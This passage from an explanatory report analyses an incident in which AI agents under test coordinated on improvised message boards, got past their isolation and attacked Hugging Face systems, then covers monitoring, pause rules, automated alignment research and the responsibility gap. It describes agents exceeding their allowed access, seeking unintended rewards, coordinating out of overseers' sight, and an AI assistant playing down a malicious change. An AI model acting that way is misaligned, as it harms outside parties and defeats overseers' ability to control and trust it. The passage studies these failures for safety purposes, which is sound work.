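METR could not rerun the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, so the role of random sampling in the attack can only be inferred.

Chance may well have decided which agent started the board. If each of 10,000 independent agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a message that would start one, at least one agent will almost certainly do so, and the others can find the message. If the agents always took the top-rated token, none would leave the message unless it was the top-rated choice in at least one of the thousands of situations they faced. In that case, an exact rerun would produce the message every time.

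Most of the attack would probably have happened even without randomness in the agents' choices. Agents had improvised message boards since May, and some had set up another one about five hours before the main board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the main board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Since so many made the same choice, it was probably the model's most likely choice in those circumstances.

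It would not even have made the attack repeatable by itself. Each agent's actions depended on when other agents posted messages and how outside servers responded, so a rerun would also need a record of both. A rerun would let investigators change one condition at a time, for instance by removing the impossible exercises, but being repeatable would not have made the attack less harmful.

AISI's results cannot settle the matter either. Mythos 5 misbehaved in only some runs, but the networks and prompts also varied between runs. A proper test would run one model many times on the same sealed network at several temperatures, with no way for the runs to affect each other.

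### Changing what a model has learned

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. This is good evidence that people can change such behaviour without retraining the model, but it does not show that the model would be safe among thousands of others, where one misbehaving agent can lead the rest to misbehave.

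OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That system did not cover the tests in July. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the run on 27 June.

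Retraining can help too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten known faults in language models. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get round a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results and tried again.

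Anthropic reports that its model Claude found fixes for all ten faults without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests the researchers had held back, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 60 per cent would thus reach 94 per cent instead of 68.

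However, the study covered only faults that public tests could already measure. OpenAI created its test for attacks on outside systems only after such an attack had happened, and a developer cannot train against a fault nobody has thought to measure. A model can also improve on a test and still have the tendency the test was meant to detect.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), published before the study, argues that automated safety research will contain errors that people miss, because training against human review leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. METR had some similar trouble with its own AI assistants, one of which played down an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

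Developers can also stop training until they understand a model's behaviour better. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence about how its models behave. Precautions have to cover internal tests as well as products, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release and did its damage during testing.

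### The responsibility gap

It may seem unfair to blame anyone for what the agents did if nobody chose or foresaw it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, because that depends partly on what it learns later. In his view, they therefore cannot fairly take all the blame, and the machine cannot take it either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

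A common reply is that makers have to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Negligence law often works this way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took a lamp inside, it fell, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

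Whether makers could have foreseen a harm depends on how broadly one describes it. Almost any maker can foresee that something will go wrong, so makers would be responsible for everything under a description that broad. They would never be responsible if the description had to be as narrow as 700 agents attacking Hugging Face to study a scorer. A reasonable description here is that agents under test would get past their isolation and use other people's systems without permission. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

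Matthias's argument is stronger for the first such event in May than for the attack in July. OpenAI already knew in May that models look for unintended ways to earn rewards, but it may not have expected them to contact each other.

Blame is harder to assign to particular people at OpenAI. One team had seen the message board, other staff decided not to stop the run in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what the first team had seen. Perhaps none of them individually knew enough to foresee the attack, but the company could have made sure that warnings reached someone with the authority to stop the tests.
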